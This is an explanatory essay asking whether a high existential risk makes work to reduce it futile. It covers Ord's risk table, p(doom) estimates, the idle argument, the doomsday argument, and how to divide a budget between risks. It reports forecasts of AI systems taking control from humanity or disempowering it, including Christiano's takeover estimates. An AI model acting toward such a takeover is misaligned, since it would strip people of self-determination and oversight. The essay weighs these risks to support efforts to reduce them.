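# Low odds of survival and the case for reducing existential risk

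## What is being asked, and what defenders of risk reduction claim

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or any other event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could have become. Nuclear war was the first such danger that people could bring on themselves. Engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer ones. A small field of philosophers, scientists and funders tries to work out how likely these catastrophes are and how to make them less likely. Whether that work is still worth doing when humanity's chances look poor matters to anyone deciding how to spend a budget, cast a vote or choose a career.

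People who think the danger is great respond to it in opposite ways. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems may well seize control from humanity within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he then called this "something we should be working incredibly hard to avoid". *Superalignment is a Fool's Errand* (Machdyne, 2025), a post on a small company's blog, describes a similar danger but concludes that "there probably isn't anything we can do to significantly reduce the risk".

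Arguments between these two camps tend to run together three theses that need separate treatment:

- The case for reducing existential risk needs high risk. If the danger were small, the money would do more good elsewhere.
- The case needs hopelessness. Only someone who thinks humanity is all but doomed has reason to put this work first.
- Hopelessness defeats the case. If nothing can change the outcome, trying to change it is a waste.

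Pessimism here means believing that existential risk is high, for example 20 per cent or more over a century. Hopelessness means believing that no available action would raise the odds of survival by an amount worth counting. A doctor can be pessimistic about a cancer that kills nine patients in ten and still prescribe a drug that reduces deaths to eight in ten. The same doctor may have no treatment for an infection that kills one patient in a hundred. If the case for reducing existential risk both required hopelessness and was defeated by it, there could never be a case at any level of danger. People mostly reach that odd conclusion by confusing pessimism with hopelessness.

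### The basic terms

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), who in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* counts as existential any risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Scholars still use this definition, including ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field. Under it, a plague that killed half of all people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, but a world government that permanently blocked all further progress could be, even if nobody died.

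Bostrom uses "existential risk" for the threat itself, but here it means the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period. A risk of 20 per cent a century therefore leaves survival odds of 80 per cent. The length of the period matters. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) traces a mood of inevitable doom back to the 1850s, when physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics and saw that the Earth must some day become uninhabitable. Perhaps nobody can do anything about that, but it has very little bearing on the odds of surviving the next hundred years.

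The classic argument that extinction is far worse than other disasters comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit holds that the difference between the two wars is by far the greater one, though he believes most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war. The first war does account for most of the deaths. With eight billion people on Earth, it would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million. But civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so the last 80 million deaths would also prevent nearly all of the history humanity could have had. Parfit expects agreement from utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness,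 and also from people who care little about sums of happiness and a great deal about science, art and moral progress.

The comparison concerns only the size of the loss, but a decision also depends on how likely the war is. The usual way to combine the two is to calculate an expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of paying $1,000 has an expected value of $10. Bostrom applies the same calculation to lives. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, the future holds about 10^16 lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point then has an expected value of 10^16 × 10^-8, or 100 million lives.

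This sum is the simplest argument for the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomically high expected value. It also rests on the large assumption that no later catastrophe will cut the billion years short, so it values each small reduction in risk as if the whole period would follow. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this assumption and argues that pessimism about existential risk makes reducing it less valuable.

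The distinction between relative and absolute reductions explains why high risk looks so important to the case. Cutting a risk from 20 to 10 per cent is a relative reduction of half and an absolute reduction of ten percentage points. Cutting a risk from 2 to 1 per cent also halves it but removes only one point. Expected value depends on the absolute reduction, so a programme that halves the risk does ten times as much good at 20 per cent as at 2 per cent, while one that removes a single point does the same good at both. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* describes the common assumption that a higher risk is more important to mitigate. That follows naturally if effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk, but otherwise needs further argument.

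### What the defenders have written

Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among people who have studied the matter. He adds that they rest heavily on subjective judgement and that the right figure might be much higher or lower. The argument for reducing the risk hardly depends on these estimates, because with 10^16 lives at stake it would hold even if the total risk were 1 per cent, or well below that, provided somebody could remove a tiny part of it.

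Bostrom rejects maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, because he finds its implications implausible. No action removes existential risk entirely, so the worst case is always extinction. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is imminent, and so ought "to start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Bostrom instead proposes maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok gives no guidance to someone who believes that no action changes that probability.

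The best-known numbers belong to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, "Russian roulette", which makes the survival odds five in six. For the twentieth century Ord's best guess is one in a hundred. The breakdown by source, which 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reproduces, is very uneven:

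| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics; unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 for each |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war; climate change; other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Pandemics that arise naturally; supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 for each |
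| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

AI alone makes up more than half of the total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning to treat the figures as orders of magnitude and not as precise or fully objective. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed, though none of the numbers had moved far.

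Ord's estimate of one in six is about 17 per cent, slightly below the 20 per cent used above as an example of pessimism. But Ord describes *The Precipice* as "not a pessimistic book", expects humanity to survive, and calls defeatism "unwarranted and counterproductive". High risk still plays a part in the argument, because Ord thinks humanity cannot survive many centuries at this level, so either the risk falls or humanity destroys itself. The hope that it falls is called the time of perils hypothesis, a name taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period.

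Ord rejects defeatism on the grounds that human action causes the greatest risks and so can address them. Humanity as a whole could certainly stop building a dangerous weapon, but it doesn't follow that a foundation or one government can get humanity to stop. A person deciding where to put money needs to know what their own money can do.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers, addresses that practical question more directly. It compares problems by scale, neglectedness (how few people already work on them) and solvability. For scale, it assumes a 3 per cent chance of extinction this century and a population of ten billion, which gives 300 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. For solvability, it guesses that $100 billion could lower the risk by one percentage point, which would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. It calls these figures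 very rough, and they are, because no record of past successes supports the estimate of one percentage point.

80,000 Hours treats a range of risk estimates as plausible, from Ord's one in six down to the roughly 1 per cent given by Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. It thinks that even 1 per cent would probably justify much more action than the world now takes, but concedes that if the risks were low enough, reducing them would no longer be the top priority. More importantly here, it also concedes that readers who are "much more pessimistic about the chances of progress" might do better to work on something conventional such as global health. This defence of risk reduction therefore requires a risk that is more than negligible, but does not require doom to be likely, and it accepts that the case would fail if there were almost no hope of progress.

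### Current estimates of doom

Ord wrote before the recent surge in AI, and published estimates now range from well below one in six to well above it. People in AI call their estimate p(doom), the probability that AI leads to some very bad outcome such as extinction. The campaign group PauseAI, which collects these figures in its *List of p(doom) values*, cautions that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon. Ranking the figures is therefore of very little use, and what each speaker thinks can still be done is more informative.

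Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the gravest view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*). They also write that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built it yet and people can still prevent it. These statements are consistent because the prediction of death is conditional on someone building it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of anyone building such a system is 60 per cent and the chance of everyone dying if they do is 99 per cent. The risk from this source is then 59.4 per cent. A treaty that lowered the chance of building it to 50 per cent would lower the risk by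 9.9 percentage points. Someone who is more confident that the system would kill everyone therefore has more reason to value such a treaty.

Yudkowsky has also given unconditional figures. A *New York Times* profile of 12 September 2025, excerpted in Currier (2025), opens with Yudkowsky telling the journalist, at their first meeting, that there was "a 99.5 percent chance" that AI would kill him. He came closest to hopelessness in a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the post's opening claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", alignment being the task of making an AI's goals match human interests. Someone who despairs of a technical solution can still seek a political one,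 as the 2025 book does. Yudkowsky dislikes the habit of quoting p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records that he would rather people compare views on the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. There is little reason to ask what that policy is without thinking that some policy might work.

Christiano has given more recent estimates, with time frames. In the Toronto lectures of November 2026 he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and of "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A takeover need not cause extinction, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He thinks that even if they lived, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination, which would count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. On 16 November, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel,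 he put the danger over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also said the figure would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

These estimates are pessimistic, and the difference between them reflects how much Christiano thinks caution could reduce the risk. According to Wells, he would still call the risk exceptionally high even if governments slowed AI development sharply. He is nonetheless trying to reduce it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his call for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. In September he had warned that "Most people could die" when announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks, according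 to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Other estimates are lower. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a 20 per cent probability of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, though Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes him cautioning that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". His estimate counts as pessimism as defined above, but he holds it tentatively. A 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in a *Guardian* review, found a median probability of 5 per cent for "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction". Respondents who had thought hard about the question gave a median of 9 per cent. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the odds of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6 per cent. Neither the survey medians nor the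 reply's estimate amounts to pessimism, let alone hopelessness.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is even more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he gives no probability of extinction and worries about lesser harms. He doubts the catastrophe but is optimistic about action, calling the lesser harms "entirely avoidable". Machdyne's post is the only plain statement of hopelessness in this group, and it uses that hopelessness to argue against a line of safety research. Everyone else in the group who expects disaster is asking for something, usually a halt.

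### The running case

The calculations from here on use a made-up example. A foundation has $100 million to spend and faces two possible existential catastrophes. Over the period it is planning for, catastrophe A is 90 per cent likely and catastrophe B is 5 per cent likely. The foundation can work on A, work on B, or help people alive now, for instance by paying for medicines. These probabilities are not estimates of the danger from AI or anything else.

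If A and B are independent, humanity's probability of surviving both is 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5 per cent. The foundation is therefore deeply pessimistic, but whether it should also be hopeless depends on how much $100 million would reduce either risk, which the case has not yet specified. Its trustees can easily find a reason for any of the three choices. A is the most likely to kill everyone, so perhaps all the money should go there. B may be far easier to prevent, but whatever the foundation achieves against B, a 90 per cent background risk remains. Background risk is the existential risk from all sources that an action does not affect. The medicines will save people whether or not the world has a long future.

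## Whether "we are doomed" means that action is useless

Someone who tells the foundation's trustees that "we are doomed" may mean that humanity's chances are poor, or that nothing the trustees do will change those chances. Many people infer the second claim from the first without noticing. Greek philosophers knew this argument more than two thousand years ago and called it the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

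### The idle argument and Chrysippus's reply

Cicero recorded the argument in *On Fate*, written in 44 BCE, which the Logic Museum website reproduces with an English translation. In it, a sick person is deciding whether to call a doctor. If the patient is fated to recover, they will recover with or without the doctor. If the patient is fated not to recover, the doctor will make no difference either. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling the doctor. Cicero adds that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as the statement "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

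Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE, accepted the Stoic belief that fate governs everything that happens, but he answered that many events are fated only together with other events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will need an opponent. In the same way, fate may include both a patient's recovery and the visit to the doctor that brings it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls such events "co-fated" and gives the example of a cancer patient. Causes may have settled long ago that the patient will seek treatment and recover, but it can still be true that the patient would die without it.

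Chrysippus allowed that some events are "simple", meaning that they will happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this example inapt, since the day of Socrates's death depends on what Socrates does. A much better example is that Socrates will die some day. Humanity's eventual end may likewise be a simple event, but its end within the next hundred years is not, so long as anything people do in that time affects whether it happens.

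The sceptic Carneades was not satisfied with this reply. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power, but some things plainly are, so earlier causes can't settle everything. Philosophers still argue about this in debates over free will, but a funder doesn't need to resolve it. Chrysippus's reply requires only that the outcome depends on the act, which can be true even if the funder's decision has causes going back to the beginning of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism says the reply "seems exactly right", but acknowledges that in the version without fate it is not at all clear which step of the argument fails.

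### The air raid

The idle argument was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War, according to the British philosopher Michael Dummett in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). In his wartime version, the siren sounds and you get up to go to the shelter. A fatalist tells you that either a bomb is going to kill you tonight or it isn't. If it is, your precautions will be ineffective, and if it isn't, they will be superfluous, so either way they are pointless. People even said of a single bomb that it either had your number on it or did not.

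Dummett argues against the claim that a survivor's precautions must have been superfluous. Suppose it is true that you will not die tonight. Then, in one sense of "if", it is also true that if you take no precautions, you will not die, simply because you are not going to die. But in that sense, it can also be true that if you take no precautions, you *will* die. Both statements can be true as long as you do take precautions, because then the condition they share is not met. So the fatalist cannot infer from the fact that you will survive that your precautions will have done nothing, since you may survive precisely because you go to the shelter.

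Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, accepts much more of the fatalist's argument and places the mistake later. Bledin grants that if you are going to die tonight, you are better off finishing your supper first, and that you are also better off finishing it if you are not. Bledin even accepts the combined statement that whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying where you are, but denies that it follows from this that you are better off staying where you are.

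Bledin's parallel case about cats shows why this distinction matters. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and one grey, and Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and one orange. One of the six is missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. If it is Rose's, it is probably orange, and if it is Pearl's, it is probably grey. This seems to imply that the two colours are not equally likely, but they are, because three of the six cats are orange and three are grey. Claims about what is likely or what is better depend on what one knows when making them. The fatalist works out what would be best for someone who already knew how the night would end, and then gives that advice to someone who doesn't know.

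Bledin also assigns probabilities and values to the outcomes of the raid. A large bomb will kill you wherever you are, a small one will kill you only if you stay at the table, and there may be no bomb at all. Each possibility has a probability of one third, whatever you do. Life is worth 100, death is worth −100, and the effort of going to the shelter subtracts 1. Going to the shelter has an expected value of about 32, and staying put has one of about −33.

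### Why the reasoning fails, in numbers

The fatalist relies on dominance, the principle that we should choose one option over another if it is better however things turn out. The principle is normally a good one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a case where it goes wrong. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has ignored the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, uses a similar example to illustrate the general rule that the possibilities across the top of a decision table must be independent of the options down the side. "Will pass" and "won't pass" are not independent of whether the student studies.

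"Humanity survives" and "humanity does not survive" break it too. Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and taking precautions reduces either value by 1. The chance of survival is 5 per cent without precautions and 15 per cent with them.

| Action | Value if humanity survives | Value if it does not | Survival odds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take no precautions | 100 | 0 | 5% | 5 |
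| Take precautions | 99 | −1 | 15% | 14 |

Taking precautions has an expected value of 0.15 × 99 − 0.85 × 1 = 14, against 5 for doing nothing. Precautions lower the value by 1 in both columns of values, so anyone who looks only at those columns will choose to do nothing. But according to the column of odds, precautions also raise the chance of an outcome worth 100 by ten percentage points, which outweighs the loss of 1.

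It is possible to keep the dominance principle and repair the table. This takes possibilities that the precautions don't influence, like the size of the bomb in Bledin's version. Assuming that precautions never cause a disaster themselves, there are three:

| Action | Humanity survives either way (5%) | Humanity survives only with precautions (10%) | Humanity dies either way (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
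| Take no precautions | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take precautions | 99 | 99 | −1 |

The expected values are still 5 and 14, but now neither option is better in every column. Doing nothing is better by 1 in the two outer columns and worse by 99 in the middle one. The idle argument leaves out the middle column, which covers cases like that of Chrysippus's patient, who recovers because the doctor comes.

The fatalist is therefore right only when the middle column is empty. If there is no chance that the precautions decide the outcome, doing nothing is better in every remaining case, because precautions use resources without changing the result. Hopelessness is the belief that this is our situation, whereas pessimism is a belief about the right-hand column, and even a probability of 85 per cent there leaves room for the other two. The starting odds do not affect this calculation. Precautions that raise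 the survival odds from 85 to 95 per cent gain the same 9 units as those that raise them from 5 to 15.

Precautions can also improve the odds and still not be worth taking. With these values, they are worth taking only if they add more than one percentage point. If they raised the odds from 5 to 5.5 per cent, their expected value would be 4.5, and doing nothing would be better. Someone who rejects them for that reason has weighed their benefits against their drawbacks, which the fatalist never does.

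### What evidence could justify certainty

A fatalist might accept all this but put the odds against us at 100 per cent rather than 85. If everyone is certain to die whatever anyone does, the middle column is empty. What would someone have to know to be certain of that?

Suppose astronomers find a comet a hundred kilometres wide on course to hit the Earth in a month. They can calculate its orbit, and engineers can list every available rocket and warhead and show that none would deflect it. Together, the orbit and the list would justify near-certainty that we are doomed, but the list is evidence about what people can do. Without it, the astronomers would know only that the comet will hit unless somebody stops it.

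Dummett argues that a person can't consistently believe both that they can predict an event will not happen and that they are able to bring it about. Likewise, no one is entitled to be certain that humanity will not survive, whatever anyone tries, without first establishing that each available action would fail. So this certainty can't be used to prove that effort is useless.

This is hard to do for the catastrophes that worry people most. Unlike a comet's orbit, nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI depend on what governments, companies and laboratories decide, and those decisions may change when people hear the forecast. Much pessimism about AI is about how people will act. In the "death with dignity" post, for example, Yudkowsky expected them to make little effort. If people fail because they hardly try, their failure is not evidence that trying would not work.

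Dummett distinguishes knowledge of the future based on causal laws from knowledge based on one's own intentions. If I have decided not to go to the shelter, I may know that I won't go, but that doesn't tell me whether the shelter would have saved me. A small country can reasonably treat the inaction of the great powers as a fact it has to live with. But when a great power gives "nobody is going to stop this" as its reason for not acting, it is partly predicting its own choice and using that prediction as an excuse.

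Showing that doom is uncertain, however, does not show that anything can be done about it. A forecaster who puts the danger at 99.5 per cent leaves half a per cent for survival, and that half a per cent might be pure luck. A situation can be hopeless at any odds. If a coin toss that nobody could influence were going to decide whether humanity survives, the chance of survival would be 50 per cent and nothing anyone did would change it.

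### The doomsday argument

The evidence so far has been about particular dangers. Another argument is meant to raise our estimate of the probability of doom without examining any danger in detail. The cosmologist Brandon Carter originated it, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length.

Suppose an urn contains balls numbered from 1 upwards, and you think there is a 1 per cent chance that it holds 200 balls and a 99 per cent chance that it holds 200,000. You draw one ball at random and it is number 100. You are 1,000 times more likely to draw that ball from a small urn than from a large one. Now imagine 20 million people in your position. Of these, 200,000 have a small urn, and about 1,000 of them draw number 100. The other 19.8 million have a large urn, and only about 99 of them draw it. So about 1,000 of the 1,099 people who draw number 100 have a small urn, and you should now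 be about 91 per cent confident that yours is small.

Now replace the balls with people. Suppose that either 200 billion humans will ever live ("doom soon") or 200 trillion will. Roughly 100 billion have been born so far, so if you numbered all humans in order of birth, yours would be somewhere around the 100 billionth. You begin by thinking, on the basis of the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on, that doom soon has a probability of 1 per cent. Then you treat your own place in the order as if someone had drawn it at random from all the humans who will ever live. This step is known as the self-sampling assumption. A place like yours is a thousand times more probable if there are only 200 billion places, so the arithmetic is the same as for the urn:

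(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) ≈ 91 per cent.

Had you started from 0.5 per cent, you would have ended at about 83 per cent.

Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, notes that about a tenth of all the humans who have lived so far are alive now. If humanity ended soon, our position in history would therefore be fairly ordinary, whereas if it went on to colonise the galaxy, we could easily be among the earliest 0.001 per cent. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, reports first putting the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent and raising it to 40 per cent after considering the argument, a smaller shift than the formula would suggest. It requires evidence that favours doom by a factor of about 13, compared with 1,000 in the example above.

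### Whether it makes effort futile

*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* rejects the conclusion some people draw from the argument, that there is no point in working on existential risk "because we're doomed anyway". It claims that the argument could make such work more urgent. For example, preventing the misuse of nanotechnology would lower the ordinary probability of doom soon, and therefore also the probability after the argument's adjustment. Leslie took a similar view. *The Long View*, a review of Leslie's book on the subject, reports the point that the argument is less a proof of doom than a way to recalculate the risks of dangerous activities.

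With the numbers above, this reply looks very strong. Effort that halves the ordinary risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent lowers the adjusted risk from 91 to 83 per cent. An absolute reduction of half a percentage point has become one of more than seven. But the magnification depends on the ordinary risk being small to begin with, and pessimists don't think it is small. The same formula, with the same factor of 1,000, gives these results when effort halves a larger risk:

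| Ordinary risk, before and after effort | Adjusted risk, before and after effort | Ordinary reduction | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 0.5% | 91.0% → 83.4% | 0.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 20% → 10% | 99.6% → 99.1% | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| 90% → 45% | 99.99% → 99.88% | 45 points | 0.1 points |

For small changes, the doomsday argument magnifies the effect of effort when the ordinary risk is below about 3 per cent and shrinks it when the risk is higher. So people who say "we're doomed anyway" are partly right. Being born early is evidence against every future in which humanity lasts a long time, including those in which it lasts because someone's efforts succeeded. A pessimist who also accepts the doomsday argument in full should therefore expect far less from those efforts than the ordinary evidence suggests. Even at its strongest, though, the argument does not reduce the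 middle column to zero. Half a percentage point remains, which is worth 0.5 if survival is worth 100, so precautions costing 1 would not be worth taking, but precautions costing less than 0.5 would be.

### Whether to believe it

The simplest good reason not to accept the argument in full is that its result depends on the prior probability of doom. The London Review of Books' *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a sceptical review, compares the argument to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test wrongly gives a positive result for about one healthy person in a hundred, so about 100 healthy people test positive for every one who is ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has a less than 1 per cent chance of having the disease, though most people think it is probable. Birth order is likewise only a piece of evidence to combine with a prior estimate. If the ordinary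 evidence put the chance of doom soon at one in 100,000, the factor of 1,000 would raise it to only about 1 per cent. Some presentations obscure how much the result depends on the prior. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, complains that the usual formulations are problematic in many ways, and looks at a version by Bostrom that gives early and late doom roughly equal probability before taking birth order into account. With totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion people, equal priors lead to a 99.9 per cent probability of early doom.

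A deeper objection is that the argument uses only half of the evidence from our existence. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations in the universe, of which 10 (1 per cent) will end early, after 200 billion people, and 990 will reach 200 trillion. Each has exactly one person who is its 100 billionth. If all you know is that you are one of those 1,000 people, the chance that your civilisation will end early is still 1 per cent. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* concedes that if there are many alien civilisations and the self-sampling assumption covers all intelligent beings, a second shift in probability exactly cancels the argument's shift towards early doom.

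The self-indication assumption gives the same result without the aliens. Under this assumption, your existence is evidence that many people exist, because a history with a thousand times as many people gives you a thousand times as many chances to be one of them. In the worked example, your existence multiplies the odds in favour of 200 trillion by 1,000, and your early place in the order then divides them by 1,000, so the probability returns to 1 per cent.

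Bostrom pointed out an awkward consequence of the self-indication assumption. If physicists had two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, and one implied a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher who accepted the assumption could tell them to cancel the experiment that would decide between the two. The theory with more observers would already be a trillion times more likely to be true. Many people find this at least as hard to believe as the doomsday argument. Both the assumption and the principle behind the doomsday argument have strange consequences, and philosophers have not agreed on which to accept.

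In *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas starts instead from David Lewis's principle that people should usually match their confidence to the known chances. If you know that a coin is fair, you should be 50 per cent confident of heads. Thomas develops a version of the principle that covers some exceptional cases, and uses it to counter the doomsday argument. Suppose you somehow knew that the physical chance of doom soon was 1 per cent. According to the doomsday argument, you should still be 91 per cent confident of it, which is the kind of gap between confidence and known chance that Lewis's principle is meant to prevent. If your confidence should follow the chances, then halving a 20 per cent chance of doom is once again worth ten percentage points. Nobody knows the real chance of extinction, and the principle doesn't supply a figure, so estimates must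 still come from people who study wars, diseases and computers.

The idea that the future is open supports a similar conclusion. Leslie (1999) refers to a weakened form of the argument, which allows that the world is probably indeterministic. If nothing yet settles how many people will ever live, no one's place can have been drawn from a fixed total. The case is then less like drawing from an urn, whose contents were settled before the draw.

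A later version of the argument, in Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), is more troubling for a funder. It reasons from our importance instead of our birth order, which Carter and Leslie used. If humanity has a vast future and people alive today can decide whether it happens, they are among the most important people who will ever exist. Anyone is very unlikely in advance to be in that position, so perhaps we should become more confident that humanity will not outlast the present era. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the Carter-Leslie one. We can escape the conclusion by becoming less confident that we can affect the long-run future. But then we would be less pessimistic about survival and more pessimistic about our ability to influence it, which may be worse for someone deciding where to put $100 million.

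Mogensen's argument doesn't show that any particular programme will fail. It gives a general reason to be suspicious of the belief that one's own generation will determine the fate of all later ones. There is much dispute over how heavily this reason should count against direct evidence about a vaccine stockpile or an arms treaty. It would be odd to let it override such evidence altogether, just as it would be odd for a lottery winner never to believe the numbers printed on the ticket.

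### Recognising fatalism in a discussion

Few people state the idle argument in full. A modern version might be, "If AI is going to kill us, no regulation will stop it, and if it isn't, regulation just gets in the way." The speaker sorts possible futures by whether AI kills us, but leaves out those in which the outcome depends on regulation. Hardly anyone is convinced by the same argument about smoke alarms: if your house is going to burn down, an alarm won't save it, and if it isn't, you have wasted the price of the alarm.

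The cheerful half of the argument is easier to miss. After a danger has passed, people often decide that the precautions were unnecessary because nothing happened. Arms control during the Cold War may have been a waste of effort, but the absence of a nuclear exchange can't show that it was, for the reason Dummett gave about the shelter.

Accusations of fatalism can also be unfair. "If we don't build it, someone else will" is often a factual claim, even though it sounds fatalistic. It means that one company's restraint would not change the outcome, because a competitor would take its place. Whether that is true depends on how many competitors there are and how far behind they are. Even if one company's restraint would change nothing, a treaty that binds all of them might. Machdyne's statement of hopelessness is also a factual claim, so it should be answered with evidence about what has been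 tried and what might work, not by pointing out a logical fallacy.

When someone says that action is useless, it helps to ask how much the odds would change if a particular person or institution did a particular thing. Someone who has reasons for being hopeless will say the odds would stay the same and explain why, while a fatalist will usually repeat the odds.

Suppose one of the foundation's trustees argues against work on catastrophe A because A is 90 per cent likely. The other trustees should ask how much the $100 million would reduce that probability. If it would reduce it to 89 per cent, they can weigh the reduction against the cost. If the trustee says it would do nothing, the trustee should explain why. A trustee who objects to work on B because preventing B will achieve little if A kills everyone anyway is not making the fatalist's mistake. That trustee may fully accept that the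 money would reduce the risk from B, and is asking how much the reduction is worth in a world that will probably end for another reason.

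## What one feared catastrophe does to the value of work on others

The trustee who objects to work on B has a point, and simple arithmetic can measure it. Suppose A and B are independent, meaning that learning whether one will happen tells you nothing about the other. Humanity survives the period only if it escapes both, so its survival odds are

(1 − risk of A) × (1 − risk of B).

This is where the running case's 9.5 per cent came from, and each further risk adds another bracket.

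If the foundation cuts B from 5 to 4 per cent, the odds of survival rise only from 9.5 to 9.6 per cent. The gain is a tenth of the reduction because in nine out of ten cases where the foundation's work stops B, A kills everyone anyway. In general, an absolute reduction in B raises the odds of survival by the size of the reduction multiplied by (1 − risk of A), and a reduction in A raises them by its size multiplied by (1 − risk of B).

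| Reduction | Other risk | Survival odds before | Survival odds after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B from 5% to 4% | A at 90% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| B from 5% to 4% | A at 10% | 85.5% | 86.4% | 0.9 |
| A from 90% to 89% | B at 5% | 9.5% | 10.45% | 0.95 |

So the trustee is right that pessimism about A makes work on B much less valuable, but it doesn't change the value of work on A. Cutting the risk of A by one percentage point would add 0.95 points to the odds of survival whether that risk stood at 90 per cent or 10, because the gain depends only on the chance of surviving B. Believing that A will probably doom us is therefore a reason to move money from B to A, if money can reduce the risk of A, but not a reason to give up on both.

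*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. That effect is separate from the one discussed here.

### Dividing a budget between risks

At these odds, cutting A by one percentage point improves the odds of survival 9.5 times as much as cutting B by one point. Eliminating B would add only half a point to the survival odds, as much as cutting A from 90 to about 89.5 per cent. But a point off A may not cost the same as a point off B. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget when each dollar spent on a risk buys the same improvement as the last. Their method divides the current odds of surviving each risk by the amount that the whole budget would add to those odds. The risk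 with the lowest ratio should get money first.

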